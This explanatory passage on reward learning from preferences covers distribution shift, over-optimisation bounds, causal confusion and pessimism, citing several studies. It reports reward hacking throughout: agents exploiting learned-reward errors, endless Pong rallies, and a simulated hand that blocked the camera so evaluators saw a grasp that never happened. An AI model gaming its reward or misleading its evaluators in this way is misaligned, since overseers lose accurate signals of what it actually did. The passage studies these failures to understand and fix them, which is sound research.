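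Penalising uncertainty worked much less well for the robots in UBP2. Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of all three bonuses after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain behaviour. The success rate fell from 86 to 51 per cent on pressing a coffee machine's button, from 78 to 31 per cent on opening a drawer and from 36 to 6 per cent on sweeping an object into a hole. They suspect that their uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but don't reliably measure risk. This doesn't contradict the language-model results, because the planner penalised several kinds of uncertainty at once and only after training.

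Shared errors limit the disagreement penalty just as they limit the average. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared two kinds of ensemble of language reward models. In one, the members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the randomness of the later training on preferences. In the other, the members were also pretrained separately. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with separate pretraining generalised better, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Some flaws appeared in every member, so all the members gave high rewards to the same bad answers and there was no disagreement to penalise.

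## Exploitation of the learned reward, and labels collected during training

An error that every network in an ensemble shares does no harm until the agent finds it. The agent probably will, because policy training makes it do more of whatever has a high predicted reward, whether or not the prediction is right. A reward model is accurate, at best, only on behaviour like that in its labelled clips. As the policy changes, the agent reaches situations that no clip showed, where the predictions are partly guesswork. This mismatch between training data and later use is called distribution shift, and in reward learning the optimisation itself causes it.

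### How a small average error becomes a large one

Let $d_D(s,a)$ be the share of the labelled steps in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the same share for policy $\pi$, and let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the size of the reward model's error there. Then

$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a) \;\le\; \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\;\sum_{s,a} d_D(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a).$$

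The sum on the right is the average error on labelled behaviour, which fitting the model can reduce. The ratio in front of it depends on where the policy goes. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 steps in a robot vacuum's clips are in the hall or at the dock, where the error is 0.01, and one is on a balcony, where the error is 5. The average error over the clips is about 0.015, but a vacuum that settles on the balcony has an average error of 5. If no clip shows the balcony, the ratio is infinite and the labels give no guarantee. Held-out comparisons come from the same clips, so they cannot reveal the problem either.

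Optimisation also selects for overestimates. Suppose a hundred unfamiliar behaviours all have a true return of 0, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the hundred predictions will average about 2.5. An agent that already has a familiar behaviour with a return of 2 would then switch to one with a true return of 0.

### Pong with no later labels

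Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their system that collected all its comparisons at the start of training. An error-free synthetic teacher provided 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,000 for each game. This version performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

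An untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones. A reward model trained on such clips can learn that losing a point is bad but very little about winning one. Under that reward, an endless rally is as good as a win. The full system scored about 20 with only 3,300 synthetic labels spread over training, so the problem was the timing of the labels rather than their number.

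### Right answers for the wrong reason

A reward model can also fail when its training clips show plenty of success. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They mixed random actions into an expert policy at six levels, from none to all, and recorded 324 trajectories per task. A program then labeled all 52,326 pairs by true reward. They fitted a reward model to these labels, tested it on 1,770 pairs from new trajectories, and trained agents on the learned reward. The results are averages over three runs.

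| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned return, trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

In the last two rows, the agents that failed the task earned more of the learned reward than the agents that succeeded. The failure therefore came from an error in the learned reward, not from weak policy training.

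In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the recorded data. The true reward decreases as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, but the model learned to reward movement towards the back of the head. Both rewards increase as the spoon moves from the front to the mouth, and they differ only when it goes past the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so an arm that spins far faster than any in the clips can get a large predicted reward.

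Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion: the model relies on something that accompanies the goal instead of the goal itself. It differs from the Pong failure in what the labels lacked. The Pong clips probably contained too little scoring to learn from. The feeding trajectories included both good and bad attempts, but very few in which the cue and the goal came apart. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* also tested several obvious remedies:

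- With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, feeding succeeded 6, 44 and 60 per cent of the time. Scratching never rose above 1.3 per cent.
- Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds helped the reaching arm a great deal. It didn't help with feeding, because there the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs.
- A larger reward network came closer to the true reward on the training data and strayed further from it on the states that the trained agent visited.
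- Choosing the model with the best validation accuracy was unreliable. With noisy labels, some models that were 99.5 per cent accurate led to worse behaviour than others that were 98.5 per cent accurate.

For scratching, the problem was partly that the reward was complex. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all these measurements but did not learn to combine them. When Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, performance improved greatly.

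A policy can make the same kind of mistake even if the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level during training. An agent may learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

### A teacher who misreads the video

The reward model can also correctly predict the teacher's preferences when the teacher has misjudged what happened. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The agent needed no notion of a teacher to learn this, because some of its movements happened to look like grasping on screen, the evaluators preferred them, and training made them more common.

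More labels of the same kind would have strengthened the behaviour, because the evaluators would have sincerely preferred it each time. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could easily judge depth. The remedy worked because somebody had noticed the trick, and the hand's real position is easy to check in a simulator. OpenAI reports the case as a single example and doesn't estimate how often such behaviour goes unnoticed.

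### Frozen reward models in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had worked well for training one agent could be used to train a second without further labels. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, although it had the finished model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its game score collapsed during training while the predicted reward rose dramatically. Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert or Seaquest.

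They attribute the weakness to timing. The learned rewards generally followed the true ones well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. An agent can sometimes exploit a reward that comes a little early. For example, if the model gives a reward for approaching a treasure, an agent could step towards it and back indefinitely without picking it up.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they had stopped collecting labels. While they were still collecting them, the score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels were noisy, but the score then recovered. Once the agent exploits a loophole often enough, the behaviour appears in clips, the teacher ranks those clips lower, and the reward model changes.

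The label schedule determines how quickly this can happen. Near the end of a run with 6,800 labels, the system collects labels for about five pairs per 100,000 steps. If the agent spends a tenth of its play exploiting a loophole, about one of those five pairs will show it. If it spends a thousandth, a pair will show the loophole about once in ten million steps. Labels collected during training therefore correct frequent exploitation much faster than rare exploitation.

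The claim also applies only to loopholes that the teacher dislikes. Labels collected throughout training did not stop the Pong agent trained on human labels from dropping the ball to get an easy hit, because its teacher's answers rewarded that behavior.

### Training a second agent on the same reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on retraining. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new agent trained afterwards on the frozen reward the relearner. Over 50 rounds, a synthetic teacher answered 2,000 questions about 50-step clips of the HalfCheetah running robot. The researchers kept the number of questions fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners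 on each.

Training the samplers for longer improved them but made the relearners worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of clips caused this. A sampler trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its clips show fast running, whereas clips from a sampler trained for 1 million steps range from poor to good. A relearner starts with random movements, so it needs a reward that distinguishes flailing from a first clumsy step. A model fitted mostly to comparisons between good runs may not provide one. The sampler didn't have this problem because the reward model was learning from clips of its clumsy movements while it was still making them.

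The effect did not appear in a simple 10-by-10 grid, where longer training left the relearners about as good as before. Another grid had two rooms, with the reward for staying in one of them. The samplers rarely left the rewarded room, so the reward model had little data on the other and sometimes gave high rewards to places there. Across 20 runs, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. (With an average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.)

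How much a failed relearner matters depends on what the reward model is for. Someone who wants one robot to run in one simulator can keep the sampler and throw the reward model away. McKinney and colleagues reply that such a method has learned only a policy, using the reward model as a training aid, and not a reward function. This is a serious objection, because the main argument for inferring a reward was that it could guide new agents in new circumstances. Nearly all the experiments described so far evaluated the sampler, and good results for samplers are weak evidence that the reward model could be used to train a new agent successfully.

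### Coverage and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what a fixed set of comparisons can guarantee. They assume that the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r = \theta^* \cdot \phi$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the features of the two options in comparison $i$, and $\hat\theta$ the weights that fit $n$ comparisons best. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

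$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta - \theta^*)\cdot\Delta_i\big)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on how large the rewards can be. The left-hand side is the typical error in the reward gap between two options that the teacher actually compared. It shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the guarantee says nothing about options that differ in ways the comparisons never tested.

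An agent that takes the option with the highest fitted reward can therefore keep choosing a worse one. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a problem with four actions in which this agent's reward is on average at least 0.1 below that of the best action, however many comparisons it has.

For example, suppose the robot vacuum's true rewards for the dock, the hall and a shed are 1, 0 and −1. The teacher compares the dock with the hall a thousand times and with the shed once. There is a 0.12 probability that the teacher picks the shed in that one comparison. If the teacher does, the best-fitting reward for the shed is the highest the permitted range allows, so the vacuum goes there and loses 2 relative to the dock. The expected loss is 0.24, and a million more comparisons of the dock and the hall would not reduce it.

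Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. Instead of one fitted reward, the algorithm keeps the set $\Theta$ of all weights that are close enough to $\hat\theta$ given the data, and it values each policy by the worst of them:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\theta \cdot (\phi(s,\pi(s)) - v)\big].$$

Comparisons only determine differences in value between options, so values are measured relative to a reference option, ideally one that is common in the data. The vector $v$ holds the features of that option. If the reference is the dock, going to the dock has a value of 0 under every candidate. A single answer about the shed leaves a wide range of candidates, some of which put the shed below the dock. The shed's pessimistic value is therefore negative, so the vacuum stays at the dock.

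The shortfall of the pessimistic policy is at most the error bound above multiplied by a coverage factor, apart from a small correction when the data leave some directions untested. The coverage factor is large if the comparisons rarely tested the features of the best policy. The data need not cover bad policies, because the algorithm avoids policies whose reward is uncertain. If the factor stays the same, collecting four times as many comparisons halves the bound. If the data do not cover the best policy, the same guarantee holds relative to any policy they do cover.

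Nobody can compute the set $\Theta$ directly for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, such as a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the data. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this by training a second network to tell the reward model's training data from the agent's new behaviour, then subtracting its estimate of the difference from the reward. None of the penalty strengths they tried helped. The agents did even worse and appeared to exploit the second network's errors as well. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a valid set of candidates.

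### How far to optimise

Language models make it easy to measure over-optimisation at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared two scores. The "gold" score came from a reward model that stood in for human preferences, and the "proxy" score came from the learned reward model that guided the optimisation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from its original ones. With $d$ now standing for the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

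$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, it rises from 0 to 1.36 at $d = 2.7$ and is back to 0 at $d = 7.4$. Beyond that point, the trained model is worse than the one it started from, although its proxy score may still be rising.

In those experiments, a KL penalty during training could limit how far the model moved from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. Larger language models started with higher gold scores and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance.

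Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that fit the language model directly to comparisons, as Rafailov and co-workers did in 2023. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the same formula described the rise and fall, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Such models exploit answer length, among other cues, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

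*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) sets out to determine how large a KL budget $M$ comparisons justify. It still starts from the 2022 pattern, in which the gold score first grows like the square root of the KL divergence and later falls, and points out that the peak for a proxy fitted to $M$ comparisons should depend on $M$.

### Fixed datasets or online labels

With a fixed dataset, teachers can label everything in one go, other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly, and nobody has to run a half-trained policy on a real robot to collect more clips. Offline algorithms, which train the policy only on recorded behaviour, also tend to keep it close to that behaviour, which is a rough form of pessimism. In a small maze study by Shin and colleagues, agents that learned from recordings and human preferences performed fairly close to agents trained on the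 true reward. A learned reward can also remain accurate under optimisation when the true reward is simple. On HalfCheetah, where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward roughly aligned with the true one once they had 7,140 comparisons.

However, Shin and colleagues found that on many standard offline tasks, a reward of zero everywhere works about as well as the true one, so a good score on those tasks is little evidence of a good learned reward. Fixed labels are a reasonable choice when the data already contain behaviour close to what the teacher wants, but a poor one when the agent has to go well beyond the data, as the Pong agent had to.

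Online labels help in those cases because they are collected on the agent's current behavior, so when the agent exploits an error, it produces the clips needed to correct it. But they do not reliably fix causal confusion. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the earlier ones, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted new comparisons very well, but the policy still performed badly. They call the experiment preliminary and do not explain the result, which suggests that the success of online labels in Atari may not carry over to every task.

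Online labels cannot fix some failures. In another of Tien and colleagues' feeding experiments, the reward model could not observe the food. Success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, as the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food either, so only the reward model needed that information. Even if a teacher marked down every spill, a reward model that receives the same inputs for a full spoon and an empty one could not learn the difference.

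Online labels also come only after the policy has acted. A teacher can't mark down a fall down the stairs until the vacuum has fallen, which is harmless in a simulator but may do serious damage in a house. Labelling eventually stops, and if the policy keeps training after that, it trains on a frozen reward, as the new agents did in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.
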